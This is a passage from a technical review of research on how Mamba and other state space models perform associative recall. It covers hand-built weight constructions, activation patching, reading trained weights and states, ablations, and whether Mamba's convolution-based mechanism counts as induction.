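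When 6 follows A, both tokens survive with strength 1 (2 − 1 for A, and 2 × 1 − 1 for 6). When B follows 6, the 6 disappears (1 − 1) and B remains with strength 3 (2 × 2 − 1). B_t and C_t read only the channels that belong to keys, so the layer stores 6 under A but never stores B under 6. It also stores nothing for a filler value that follows another value, because B_t is then zero. A query for A returns the 6 from A's slot, along with some copies of A that the output layer ignores.

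If a random filler key such as B comes directly before the query A, some of B gets into C. This is harmless because C then reads A's slot with strength 3 and B's with strength 1, so A's result is still larger, at 6 compared with 3.

In Mamba-2, the convolution for B passes on the previous token, while the convolutions for the content and C pass on the current one. Keys and values never mix in one vector, so the layer doesn't need thresholds to separate them, and both can have short codes. In the original Mamba, Huang and colleagues shorten only the value codes, because each key needs its own channel and slot. Their Mamba-2 solution is much smaller because its key codes can be short too.

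Part of this advantage arises because their model of the original block leaves out the projection that doubles the number of channels. Koren and colleagues use that doubling to keep the previous and current tokens apart, which lets them compress keys in the original Mamba as well.

At fixed numerical precision, the logarithmic state size for Mamba-2 also can't be enough for arbitrarily long lists. F random values carry F log₂ V bits of information, while the state size in the table grows only with powers of log F. The proof keeps the overlap ε constant, although more pairs produce more leaks.

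Huang and colleagues describe an input that breaks the construction. If every key except A has the same value, their leaks add up on that value, and it can overtake the right answer once ε(F − 1) exceeds 1. With an overlap of 0.1, 12 pairs are enough. Reducing the overlap helps, but the required code length grows as 1/ε², so guaranteeing correct recall on such inputs requires codes whose length grows much faster than log F.

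**S4D.** With a fixed B and C, the state can't file different keys in different slots. Huang and colleagues therefore give each key its own group of channels. For two keys and two values, four channels are enough, one for each possible pair:

```
             A-3   A-6   B-3   B-6
key A         10    10     0     0
key B          0     0    10    10
value 3        1     0     1     0
value 6        0     1     0     1
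```

The convolution computes ten times the previous token plus the current one, minus 100, and ReLU again sets negative results to zero. When 6 follows A, the four results are 0, 1, −100 and −99, so only the A-6 channel is nonzero, with a value of 1. When 3 follows B, only the B-3 channel is nonzero. Every other combination, such as a key after a value, gives only zeros.

The state adds these up, so after A 6 B 3 it holds 0, 1, 1, 0. When the query A arrives, the gate multiplies the state by A's vector, 10, 10, 0, 0. Only the A-6 channel stays nonzero, so the answer is 6. Shorter value codes reduce the width from F × V to the F log V in the table.

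A layer can therefore perform recall without selective update. The convolution can join each key to its value, a plain running sum can accumulate the pairs, and the gate can pick out the right one. Selectivity lets the layer spread pairs across slots, so it needs far fewer channels.

### When a key returns with a new value

All these circuits assume that each key has only one value. In A 6 B 3 A 9 A, Koren and colleagues' layer stores both 6 and 9 under A, so the final query returns an equal mixture of the two. Koren and colleagues also trained simplified one-layer models on lists where keys reappeared with new values and the model had to give the latest. With n values per key, accuracy was about 1/n, no better than choosing one at random.

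Two layers solved the problem. According to Koren and colleagues, the first layer reads the currently stored value, and the second writes the difference between the new value and the old one. For example, adding "9 minus 6" to a slot that holds 6 leaves 9.

Huang and colleagues perform induction in one layer by changing Mamba's architecture. In the original Mamba, erasing the old value stored for token A would also damage what the same channels hold for token B. Their variant varies the step size by slot instead of by channel. When a token arrives after A, the layer clears A's slot, leaves the others alone, and writes the new token. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this works exactly with a width of 2V and V slots, even though every token can be both a key and a value.

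In training, the variant matched or outperformed ordinary Mamba at every size tested. Many test sequences had one token that appeared only near the start and near the end. Ordinary Mamba can favour recent values by letting everything fade, but then it also loses a pair it must keep for a long time.

### A solution may exist without training finding it

An explicit set of weights proves that a layer of a given size can do the task. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error, and it may not reach the explicit set. Huang and colleagues leave this problem, along with generalisation, to future work.

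They also trained models to check the predicted sizes, using up to 32 pairs and keeping the best of seven runs. The predicted widths separated the models that reached perfect accuracy from the others reasonably well. The results support the predicted growth more than the exact sizes, since the formulas leave out constant factors. For example, no Mamba-2 model with fewer than 4 log F slots reached perfect accuracy.

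The original Mamba models did not reach perfect accuracy with fewer than F slots. Because F is both the number of pairs and the number of possible keys in this test, the result doesn't show which one sets the limit. Koren and colleagues trained a layer with 16 slots to perfect recall of 16 pairs drawn from 64 possible keys, so a layer evidently doesn't need a slot for every possible key.

Koren and colleagues also report the best of several runs, three or five depending on the experiment. This is a sensible way to find out what a layer can store, as they say, but it leaves out the runs in which training failed. A developer who trains a large model only once has no other runs to choose from.

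The gap is clearest in circuits without convolution. The two-layer solution above works for plain associative recall, where each value directly follows its key, but in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Mamba without convolution learned only ATR.

*Mamba as Measure-Valued Associative Memory* proves that two-layer Mamba models can learn a generalised form of recall from examples at close to the best possible rate. The proof covers only models whose training error is close to the lowest achievable. It leaves open the hardest part, which is whether ordinary training produces such models.

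The proofs also don't single out one mechanism. A layer can achieve exact recall by copying into two sets of channels, by using thresholds, or by gating. Koren and colleagues report that their trained linear layers resemble the first, but a full Mamba block has the parts for any of them. The proofs don't determine the timing of the write either. In Mamba-2, delaying the content by one token and B by two would make the layer store 6 under A when the token after 6 arrives, and recall would still be exact.

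## Interventions on small models trained to recall

Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford University trained their own models and looked for where each key is combined with its value. Their paper, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, went through three versions between May 2025 and January 2026, and in that time they changed their answer on whether Mamba does induction.

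### Corrupting a key and restoring it

The researchers trained small models from scratch on associative recall. Each input lists 32 key-value pairs, followed by a divider and a single query. Keys and values come from separate sets that together contain 8,192 tokens. The main models have two layers and a width of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. For each width, the researchers tried a range of learning rates and kept the best model. They trained a transformer, Mamba and several other attention-free designs, including Hyena, H3, DeltaNet and Based. Based alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size state much as Mamba does.

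This setting differs greatly from a working language model. Two Mamba blocks of width 256 contain fewer than a million weights, and an input is only about 66 tokens long. The model is trained only to predict the single answer at the end. Keys and values also alternate, so the token after a value is always another key or the divider. A model can exploit this pattern, which ordinary prose doesn't have.

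The main score is the probability a model assigns to the right value. At width 256 the transformer scored 100%, Based 98.5%, Mamba 90.3% and DeltaNet 84.8%. Hyena reached 29.9%, and H3 learned almost nothing.

Arora and colleagues used patching to find out how the successful models performed recall. They first corrupted the input so that the query no longer matched any key in the list, which in the short example means changing A 6 B 3 A to C 6 B 3 A. This cut every successful model's score to a few per cent, roughly what it would get by guessing among the listed values. They then ran the corrupted input again, but at one position they replaced the vector entering the second block with the one from the same position in the original run.

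If restoring the activation at the key's position recovers the answer, the first block has left the key in place and the second block does the whole task. If restoring the value's position recovers the answer, the first block has carried the key there, as a previous-token head would, and the second block uses it. Arora and colleagues took this second result as evidence of induction. If only restoring the query's position recovers the answer, the first block has already found it. They called the first and third cases direct retrieval, because a single block does the whole task.

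| Model | Intact input | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, width 256 | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based, width 256 | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba, width 256 | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| Mamba, width 32 | 74.4% | 3.2% | 70.9% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

In the patching experiments, the transformer and Based recover completely at the value and not at all elsewhere. Mamba recovers completely at the query, including at widths 64 and 128. The width-32 model differs only in that recovery occurs in its second block instead of its first.

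Mamba can do the task with only one block, as expected if a single block does all the recall in the two-layer model. A one-layer Mamba of width 256 answered 96.25% of queries correctly, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version. One-layer transformers and one-layer Based models failed. In three-layer Mamba models, the first layer usually wrote the answer to the query position, the last layer sometimes did, and the middle layer never did. Koren and colleagues proved that a single layer can be enough for recall, and these experiments show that ordinary training finds single-layer solutions even when the model has more layers.

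On this evidence, Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba and most of its relatives don't solve recall by induction.

### Inside the first block

Direct retrieval describes where the answer first appears, but not how the block finds it. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora and colleagues listed this gap among its limitations. The optimised GPU code that runs a Mamba layer doesn't expose its intermediate values, so they couldn't patch those values. For the revision, they loaded the trained weights into a slower, plain PyTorch implementation, checked that the models performed as before, and patched the output of the short convolution.

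With the default window of four tokens, corrupting the first token of A 6 B 3 A changes the convolution's output at positions 1 to 4. The researchers restored that output at a single position and averaged the results over 64 inputs. If the layer writes the key-value pair when it processes the value, restoring the output at position 2 should recover the correct answer.

In nine of the trained models, the key's information instead appeared at position 3, where the next key arrives. Only one model carried it to the value, and did so in its second layer. That model had a width of 32, so it is probably the exception in the table above.

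Most of these models therefore use a delayed write. The timing determines which tokens the convolution's channels have to pass on:

| What the layer needs | Write at the value | Write at the next key |
|---|---|---|
| 6, as the content | current token | one token back |
| A, for the write vector B_t | one token back | two tokens back |
| A, for the read vector C_t at the query | current token | current token |

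Koren and colleagues' circuit follows the middle column. Surprisingly, training favours the right-hand column, even though it needs three kinds of channel instead of two. A similar delay appears in pretrained Mamba models, where there is more evidence about possible causes.

Arora and colleagues restored the convolution's whole output, which feeds the content, B, C and the step size. They didn't use path patching to separate these routes, so the result is consistent with the key travelling through B but doesn't test that idea. They also corrupted only keys, so we can only infer from the block's equations that the same write includes the value.

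The result is also limited evidence of how common the delay is, because all these models learned the same task, with a key or a divider after every value. A model trained on less regular sequences might time its writes differently.

### Why the verdict changed

In the earlier text, Arora and colleagues contrasted induction, which stores the association at the value as an intermediate step, with Mamba, which writes it directly to the query position. They already credited the short convolution for making recall possible, but they did not call the result induction. The January 2026 abstract is more cautious, saying only that state space models (SSMs, the family that includes Mamba) "seem to" form associations at the last position. It also says that Mamba implements induction, "not via the SSM, but instead via short convolutions".

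The measurements between the blocks remain valid, but the researchers changed their interpretation after looking inside a block. Based uses a convolution to bring the key to the value and linear attention to retrieve the pair later, and Mamba divides the work in much the same way between its convolution and its state. But Based has the two parts in separate layers, so the joined pair is visible at the boundary between them, while a Mamba block contains both. The original test was therefore partly measuring how each architecture groups its components into layers.

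The same comparison also weakens the paper's claim that Mamba's lower score reflects a lower capacity of direct retrieval than of induction. Arora and colleagues cite Jelassi and colleagues for this difference in capacity, but Based also retrieves from a fixed-size state, and it scored 98.5%. A fixed-size memory limits how much a model can store, whichever layer joins the key to the value. Mamba's remaining errors need another explanation, and training difficulties may account for part of them, since the one-layer model did better than the two-layer one.

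### Does a one-layer mechanism count as induction?

If induction means only completing a pattern from context, every model that recalls correctly does it. The dispute is whether the term should also imply a particular mechanism.

In the forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien traces the ambiguity to two Anthropic papers. Elhage and colleagues (2021) described the two-step circuit in two-layer attention-only transformers. Olsson and colleagues then defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, which let them look for these heads in models whose circuits were too complicated to work out. Variengien found that people often merge the two definitions and so believe that researchers understand the mechanism in large models.

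Under a strict reading of the mechanistic definition, Mamba has no induction heads because it has no attention layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes induction heads as consisting of two attention layers. It argues that two layers are necessary because, in a sequence such as A B ... A, the B and the second A initially have no information in common.

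That argument holds for an ordinary transformer, but not for a layer that begins with a convolution. The convolution gives the two positions something in common before any matching takes place. Olsson and colleagues had made essentially this point in 2022. They noted that a transformer needs its second layer only because the vector an induction head matches against has to depend on two tokens, the one at that position and the one before it. To test this, they let each attention head blend its key vectors (the vectors it compares with the query) across neighbouring positions:

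```
new k_j = a k_j + (1 - a) k_(j-1)
```

Here k_j is the key vector at position j, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer transformers became much better at using earlier context, which they otherwise barely learn to do. In models with two or more layers, the same ability appeared earlier in training.

The blend is a width-two convolution applied only to the key vectors, so one-layer induction had a precedent, which Arora and colleagues cite. It is not quite a direct precedent, because Olsson and colleagues measured how much the models' predictions improved later in the text but didn't trace a key through the network.

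*Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a companion to Variengien's post, gives a looser mechanistic definition of an induction head as a head that copies by composition. This means that the head computes its query or key vector from an earlier component's output. Mamba's recall layer seems to meet this definition if the convolution counts as the earlier component, which it probably should, since it performs the same function as a previous-token head.

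The delayed write is harder to reconcile with the usual definitions. Arora and colleagues' original criterion was that the key's information should reach the value's position, but in nine of the models it goes to the position after the value instead, even inside the block. A version of Olsson and colleagues' behavioural test would have the same problem, because it looks for attention to the token after the key's earlier occurrence. In a Mamba layer with a delayed write, the hidden attention weights at the query should be largest at the next key, B, even though the layer retrieves 6 from there.

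Calling Mamba's mechanism induction therefore means relaxing the definition's requirements on both layer and position. This seems reasonable, because Mamba still attaches the key to its value, then matches a later query against the key and returns the value. But the predictions people make about transformers don't carry over to Mamba. The companion post argues that mechanistic definitions are valuable because they let researchers predict what will happen when they remove a part. A two-layer transformer loses its ability to recall if it has only one of its layers, while Mamba did slightly better with one layer than with two.

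Later researchers have adopted the revised wording. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) cites the study as locating Mamba's induction in its short convolution.

### How wide the convolution has to be

If the convolution joins the key to the value, narrowing it far enough should prevent recall. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba models with convolutions of width 4, 3, 2 and 1, and with none. Models with a width of 2 or more learned the task. Performance was close to zero with a width of 1, which lets a channel rescale the current token but not access earlier ones, and was no better without a convolution.

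The success at width 2 also shows that recall does not require the delayed write seen at the default width, though training tends to produce it. When B arrives in A 6 B 3 A, a window of two tokens covers only 6 and B, so a single layer must already have joined A to 6 when 6 arrived. Arora and colleagues found no sign that the narrower models had switched to a two-layer mechanism, so these models must have learned to write the pair when the value arrives.

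Based gave a similar result. It failed when its convolution was narrower than two tokens, and also when a long convolution that could span the whole input replaced the short one. The long convolution includes the previous token, but the model probably failed to learn to single it out from all the others.

Transformers must also identify the previous token, and they rely on position embeddings, which are numbers added to each token's vector to mark its place in the sequence. When Arora and colleagues trained transformers of width 256 without these embeddings, recall accuracy fell from 100% to 5.62%. Mamba doesn't need position embeddings because its convolution weights tokens by how far back they are. The attention-free models generally did worse with them.

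Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba needs short convolutions to perform recall. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) disputes this on the ground that better-tuned learning rates recover much of the ability without them. A short convolution is not sufficient, since Hyena also has one and its best score was under 30%.

### Keys and values that are not neighbours

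In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, which suits a short convolution. Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall (ATR) to remove this regularity. It generates each sequence from a random grammar, a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases. Every phrase ends in a head token, the parent of the other tokens that the same rule introduces, including the heads of smaller phrases. The model reads the sequence, receives one token as a query, and must give its parent.

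An English phrase such as "a very old dog" has this shape. "Dog" is the head of the phrase and the parent of "a" and "old", while "old" is the parent of "very". The correct answer for "very" is the next word, but for "a" it is three words away. In ATR the tokens have no meaning, and the main experiments use only 20 of them.

With its convolution, Mamba again retrieved the answer within a single block. Without the convolution, it scored 93.4% at width 256 by using two blocks. The first used its state to carry the key to the value, and the second retrieved the pair.

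Yet Mamba without convolution failed on ordinary recall, which seems simpler. Weights that solve that task exist too, so training must be failing to find them. Perhaps the varying distances in ATR train the first block to carry information forward more generally, whereas ordinary recall requires it to isolate exactly one preceding token.

A less interesting explanation is that ATR is easier. A model has to choose among 20 tokens instead of thousands, and because the grammar stays the same throughout training, it can learn which parents are likely. A one-layer transformer, which fails at ordinary recall, got 74.69% on ATR, compared with 96.25% for two layers, so much of the task evidently doesn't require the two-step mechanism. Arora and colleagues ran into the same problem with queries that asked for a token's rightmost sibling instead of its parent. Nearly all the models scored above 80%,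 and the researchers suspect the reason is that the grammar's rules often determine the answer. They left those queries out of their main results.

They also checked how much the models had memorised by withholding 20% of the possible query-answer combinations from training. A transformer of width 256 scored 95.62% on familiar combinations and 68.12% on new ones. Mamba seemed to memorise more than the other architectures, though it still generalised somewhat. H3, which could hardly do ordinary recall, beat Mamba on the new combinations at three of the five widths. Mamba's 93.4% without convolution is therefore not comparable with its 90.3% on ordinary recall.

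The patching results are more informative than the scores here because they show that at least part of the answer came from the sequence itself. Corrupting the key reduced performance, and restoring it at the value brought back most of the performance. Changing the key would not have affected a model that answered purely from its knowledge of the grammar.

What the ordinary Mamba does on ATR is less clear. A convolution of width four can join "a" to "dog" in the example, but not to a parent any further away, yet one-layer Mamba models performed well. They may have compensated by using what they had learned about the grammar, or their state may combine tokens in a way that the simple account of recall omits. Arora and colleagues' finding that retrieval takes place within one block is compatible with both explanations.

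## Reading the weights and state of trained models

Patching showed where small Mamba models join a key to its value, but not what their weights compute. Koren and colleagues read the weights directly to find out whether training arrives at the circuit they had designed on paper. They found a close match in a one-layer, entirely linear model with a two-token convolution and no gate, activation function, normalisation or decay. It is less certain how much of this result carries over to a full Mamba block.

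### Different weights, same function

Very different weights can compute the same thing, so comparing the learned weights with the designed ones number by number would not work. For example, the embedding, which gives each token its code of D numbers, could rotate every code in the same way, and the next matrix, W_p, could undo the rotation. Both matrices would look different, but the output of W_p would be the same.

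The convolution has a similar problem. In the designed circuit, one channel carries the previous token and another carries the current one. A trained layer could use their sum and difference instead:

```
                        w_0    w_1    result
designed    channel 1    0      1     previous
            channel 2    1      0     current

equivalent  channel 1    1      1     current + previous
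            channel 2    1     -1     current - previous
```

Half the sum of the last two channels is the current token, and half their difference, the first minus the second, is the previous one. In a linear layer, the matrices that follow the convolution can do this arithmetic, so recall would be identical. But someone inspecting the convolution weights would find no channel that simply passes on the previous token.

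The slots of the state are just as arbitrary. Without decay, B and C affect the output only through their dot product, and rotating both the same way leaves the dot product unchanged.

### Two matrices that determine the output

Koren and colleagues get around this by multiplying weights together until the arbitrary choices cancel. With a window of two tokens, whatever the layer computes from its input at one position depends only on the current token and the previous one. A list of 2V numbers, with a single 1 for each of the two tokens, therefore describes the position completely. Let pair_t be that list, and let M be the matrix that combines the embedding E, the projection W_p and the convolution, so that x_t = M pair_t. The two products are then

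```
match   =  (S_B M)^T (S_C M)        2V × 2V
return  =  E^T W_o M                 V × 2V

output_t = sum over s ≤ t of
    (return pair_s) × (pair_s^T match pair_t)
```

The match matrix scores how well the content stored at position s fits the query at position t. The return matrix determines the token that position s contributes if it fits. E appears again at the end because the model uses the same codes to score its possible answers. No other weights enter the formula, so two layers with the same match and return matrices produce the same output for every input.

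If training has found the designed circuit, both matrices should be mostly zeros. The match matrix has four blocks, one for each way of comparing a token at the stored position with a token at the query position:

| | Query position: previous token | Query position: current token |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored position: previous token** | 0 | close to the identity |
| **Stored position: current token** | 0 | 0 |

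The return matrix has two blocks. The block for the stored position's previous token should be zero, and the block for its current token should be close to the identity.

In the sequence A 6 B 3 A, the query position holds 3 as its previous token and A as its current one. The nonzero block compares A with the token before each stored position. The only match is position 2, where 6 follows A, so the return matrix passes on 6. Weights in the other blocks would retrieve the wrong tokens. With a current-to-current block, for example, A would match its first occurrence and the layer would return A.

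Linear layers trained on MQAR have almost exactly this structure. The blocks that should be zero are close to zero, and the pattern recurs in models with different widths and state sizes. Koren and colleagues show this with images of the matrices but don't measure the fit numerically.

In a window of two tokens, A and 6 appear together only at position 2, so a linear layer that solves the task almost has to match on the previous token and return the current one. The test confirms that the theory describes these layers correctly, but there were few other mechanisms for it to rule out. It can't detect a delayed write, which requires a window of at least three tokens. Most of the models that Arora and colleagues patched had the default window of four, and they did delay the write.

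### Copying values and shifting keys

The convolution's weights are hard to interpret, for the reason given above, but the two matrices show its effect on a real sequence. Koren and colleagues took an MQAR sequence and compared the token that each position would return with the token at every position. The two agreed when the positions were the same, so each position returns its own token. They then used the match matrix to find which token each position responds to. Here the agreement was one place off, so each position responds to the token before it.

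The convolution therefore copies values and shifts keys by one place, as in the designed circuit. These comparisons reuse the same two matrices, so they illustrate the finding on real input but don't independently confirm it.

The same calculation gives the layer's hidden attention map, the table of weights that each position puts on earlier ones. In the designed circuit with one-hot tokens, the last row of the map for A 6 B 3 A has a single nonzero weight, on the 6. Maps from trained layers look like noisy versions of the ideal ones.

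Retraining provides separate evidence that the convolution is important. Koren and colleagues started with a one-layer Mamba that lacked only normalisation. They then removed further parts one after another and trained each version from scratch with five random seeds. Every sequence had 64 tokens and contained 16 pairs from a vocabulary of 128. The layer had 16 slots and a width of 64.

| Version | Accuracy |
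|---|---|
| One-layer Mamba without normalisation | 100% |
| Decay also removed | 100% |
| Gate also removed | 100% |
| Activation function also removed | 100% |
| Convolution narrowed from four tokens to two | 100% |
| Convolution narrowed to one token | 6% |

A convolution one token wide can't combine neighbouring tokens, so the last version can only guess among the 16 listed values.

The other rows show that a linear layer can do the whole task, so it is a reasonable model to study. A full Mamba block may still use its gate or activation function. A layer trained with a gate may come to depend on it, even if a layer trained without one does equally well.

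### Pairs the layer should ignore

The designed circuit stores every token under the one before it, so it also stores pairs that MQAR never tests, such as B under 6 in the list A 6 B 3.

Useless pairs of this kind outnumber the real ones. In the layout that Koren and colleagues analyse, the query section alternates between queries and random filler tokens. For the 64-token sequences above, the approximate numbers of neighbouring pairs by the end are as follows:

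| First token, then second | In the list | In the query section |
|---|---|---|
| Key, then value | 16 | 8 |
| Value, then key | 16 | 8 |
| Key, then key | 0 | 16 |

Only 16 of the 64 pairs are facts that the layer needs to store.

Trained layers suppress most of the others, which explains why the nonzero blocks of the two matrices have more structure than plain identity matrices. Koren and colleagues interpret this structure as a way of keeping keys and values apart in two places.

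The trained match matrix gives keys and values perpendicular codes, as a designer could do by hand. A query for a key therefore has zero overlap with every pair that begins with a value.

When key C directly follows key B, the layer stores C under B. A query for A may overlap slightly with B and so retrieve a little of C. But the return matrix also separates keys from values, so this doesn't raise the score of any candidate value.

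About 24 of the 64 pairs remain, made up of the 16 facts and about eight accidental pairs in which a filler value follows a query. A layer that receives only two neighbouring tokens can't distinguish these accidental pairs from facts. With a single query straight after the list, there are no accidental pairs, and suppression halves the number of stored pairs that can interfere.

According to Koren and colleagues, the layer doesn't write pairs that begin with a value into the state. But the zero overlap shows only that a query for a key won't retrieve these pairs. For example, B stored under 6 may be missing from the state, or it may be present in a direction that no key's read vector overlaps with.

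The distinction makes no difference for MQAR, but it does for induction. If B is stored under 6, the layer could still complete "6, then B" when 6 returns. If it isn't, the layer lacks half of the designed circuit's ability. Training on MQAR doesn't reward keeping that half, which may be related to Mamba's failure on the two-token values that You et al. tested.

### Turning the state back into a table

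The weights are the same for every input, while the state holds the pairs from one particular list. Koren and colleagues also tried to read those pairs from the state.

An ideal memory of the list A 6 B 3 would be a table with a column for every possible query and a row for every possible answer. It would contain a 1 in column A at row 6, a 1 in column B at row 3, and zeros elsewhere. The designed circuit with one-hot tokens holds these two 1s in its state, plus a third in column 6 at row B for the useless pair 6 B. For a vocabulary of 128 tokens, the table has 16,384 cells.

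A layer with a width of 64 and 16 slots has far less room. Only 1,024 numbers remain once W_o has selected the part of the state that affects the output. In trained layers, these numbers look random when plotted as a grid. Nearly all of them are nonzero, and there is no visible trace of individual pairs.

The inversion recovers the table in five steps:

1. Run the trained layer over the list and save its state.
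2. For each token in the vocabulary, compute the read vector C that the token would produce as a query.
3. Multiply the saved state by each of these read vectors. The result for A is what the layer would retrieve if A came next.
4. Apply W_o, then compare the result with every token's code, which gives a score for each possible answer.
5. Put the scores for each query in a column of their own.

The recovered table closely resembles the ideal one, with high values at the stored pairs and near zero elsewhere. Koren and colleagues found this in models of several sizes. The table can be compressed this much because it is almost empty. With 16 pairs, only 16 of its 16,384 cells contain a 1.

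This shows that the state contains the pairs and that a fixed linear transformation can extract them. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it looks, because the column for A is almost exactly the output the layer would give for the query A. If the layer recalls correctly, the right row must have the highest score for every key on the list, so that part of the table repeats the accuracy result.

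The columns for other keys are also close to empty, so a query for an unlisted key retrieves very little. This result is more informative because MQAR never scores such queries, and the layer could have learned to return some value at full strength.

The method also can't reveal information in the state that no query would retrieve, because it uses the layer's own read vectors. That information may include the suppressed pairs.

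### How far the hash-table comparison holds

Koren and colleagues describe the state as a hash table, a standard way for programs to store key-value pairs. A hash function converts each key into a short code, which determines where the program puts the value. To look up a key, the program recomputes its code and reads from the same place.

The Mamba layer performs the same operations. A fixed linear map shortens each key to N numbers, and the layer stores the value's code under them. The layer applies the same map to a query, so the query matches its own key and retrieves the value. Both methods save space by giving up the guarantee that codes never clash.

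An ordinary hash table puts each value in one place, while the Mamba layer spreads it over all the slots. Suppose the layer in the retraining experiment instead assigned each of its 64 possible keys to one of its 16 slots, four keys to a slot. With 16 pairs in the list, a queried key would share its slot with at least one other stored pair 56% of the time, and the layer would retrieve a mixture of values. The trained layers recall perfectly, so they must distinguish keys by combinations of slots.

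Spreading also distinguishes the trained layers from the solution Huang and colleagues constructed for the original Mamba, in which each key has its own slot. Koren and colleagues had to decode the keys as well as the values to make the state readable, and they argue that decoding the values would have been enough if each key had its own slot in trained layers.

That argument isn't decisive for a linear layer without decay. Its slots can be rotated freely, and a rotation would make even a layout with one key per slot look scrambled. The number of slots is better evidence, because 64 keys can't each have their own slot when there are only 16.

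A hash table also normally keeps the original key beside the value, so the program can check for a clash or report that a key is missing. The Mamba layer has no such check and returns a weighted sum of everything it has stored, so a query for a missing key produces a faint mixture of values.

When an existing key gets a new value, a hash table replaces the old value, but a single linear Mamba layer mixes the two, as described earlier. The layer's state is therefore more like a sum of overlapping records than a set of separate slots, although the hash table comparison still explains why compressed codes are enough.

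### What the linear layer leaves out

The two combined matrices exist only because every step between the token and the dot product is linear. In a full Mamba block, SiLU comes between the convolution and the matrices S_B and S_C, so the weights on either side of it cannot be multiplied into one matrix. The gate then rescales the output differently for each token, and decay makes the match depend on distance as well as on the tokens.

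These parts also rule out some of the equivalent sets of weights that made the raw weights hard to read. SiLU acts on each channel separately, so replacing "previous" and "current" with their sum and difference would change what the layer computes. Slots that fade at different rates are no longer interchangeable either. Individual weights may therefore be more meaningful in a full block than in a linear layer, even though no pair of matrices summarises them.

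Koren and colleagues offer indirect evidence about full Mamba layers. After they fit one constant, accuracy depends on width and state size in much the same way as in linear layers. They acknowledge that this similarity is empirical and doesn't prove the two kinds of layer are equivalent. It also can't show when the layer writes each pair, because a layer that writes one token late stores the same number of pairs in the same space and so should have similar limits.

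A linear layer without decay can't forget, since it adds every pair and keeps it permanently. Grégoire Le Corre, Ningyuan Huang and Alberto Bietti examined a different simplified Mamba in a workshop paper, *How does Mamba perform associative recall?* (2025). They trained it on MQAR with a small vocabulary. According to Koren and colleagues' summary, they identified write, read and forget behaviours but did not address capacity.

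Selective update can govern all three behaviours, so a layer that has it can treat a listed value differently from filler.

Selective update can protect stored pairs because, as Huang and colleagues show, it can counteract the fading of memory. In a slot where A is −1, a constant step size of 0.1 would leave 0.25% of a pair after 60 further tokens, but 94% would remain if the step size fell to 0.001 during those tokens.

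A layer with a variable step size could also suppress useless pairs by taking a very small step whenever a key follows a value, so that B stored under 6 hardly enters the state. The linear layers had no step size to adjust, so they could suppress pairs only through the codes.

The retraining results suggest that short MQAR sequences don't require this control over fading. Removing decay left accuracy at 100%, so on this task a variable step size may mainly compensate for a problem that decay creates. It matters more that B and C depend on the token. With both fixed and no gate, every stored position would get the same weight whatever the query was, so the layer couldn't choose between 6 and 3.

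## Retraining with parts removed or changed

Patching shows which parts a trained model relies on, while retraining without a part shows whether a model can learn to do the task without it, perhaps in a different way. Results for the short convolution conflict. Without it, Koren and colleagues' simplified layer did no better than guessing, and Arora and colleagues' Mamba models scored close to zero. But in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto report 98% accuracy for a one-layer Mamba without the convolution.

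### A narrow range of learning rates

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspected that Mamba models had seemed incapable in earlier comparisons because their learning rates were badly tuned, and they tested this with more than 3,000 training runs. Their MQAR tasks had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and ranged from 4 pairs in 64 tokens to 64 pairs in 512.

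Two-layer transformers solved the task across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly within a narrow band, which a coarse search over learning rates could miss. With a finer search, two-layer Mamba models solved sequences much longer than their width, on which they had previously seemed to fail.

Okpekpe and Orvieto then removed parts from one-layer Mamba models and added convolutions to one-layer attention models:

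| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, query vectors convolved | 2% |
| Attention, key vectors convolved | 99% |
| Attention, value vectors convolved | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without gate | 98% |
| Mamba's state layer alone, followed by an MLP | 98% |

The result for key vectors fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that blending neighbouring key vectors helps one-layer transformers. The result for value vectors is harder to explain. In the sequence A 6 B 3 A, a head that matches the second A to the first would retrieve information only about the first A and any earlier tokens, because a convolution over past tokens can't move information about the 6 back to position 1.

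The result for Mamba without a convolution is also surprising, given the earlier argument that a single layer can't tell which value belongs to which key. But that argument doesn't cover selective update, and it assumes that each token contributes separately to the final scores. That assumption may not hold here, because what Okpekpe and Orvieto call one layer includes an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position after the state layer. Slots that fade at different rates carry some information about how long ago each token arrived, which an MLP could in principle use to identify the value that came just after A. Okpekpe and Orvieto didn't trace the mechanism, so this is only one possibility.

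They conclude that Mamba's ability to recall comes from its state layer. That may be true of the models they trained without a convolution, but an ordinary Mamba could still use its convolution to recall, as Arora and colleagues' patching suggests it does.

### Width, depth and training curves

Every recurrent model improved with greater width. A one-layer Mamba of width 64 could recall 16 pairs from 256 tokens, while a one-layer Hyena needed a width of 1,024. One-layer attention failed even at a width of 2,048, but with a second layer the smallest transformer solved the task.

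Width also helped more than depth in copying. A 12-layer Mamba of width 1,024 scored 0%. Doubling its depth raised the score to 16%, while widening it to 1,408 raised it to 100%. Both larger models had about 150 million parameters. If they also had the same number of slots per channel, the deeper one had about 45% more state in total, so a lack of total memory can't explain its lower score. Either the size of each layer's state matters more, or deep Mamba models are harder to train.

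Okpekpe and Orvieto also looked for signs of induction heads in the training curves. Olsson and colleagues had seen a sudden change in the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) when induction heads formed in transformers with several layers. One-layer attention and one-layer Mamba both showed a similar bump, but attention's accuracy did not improve, while Mamba went on to solve the task.

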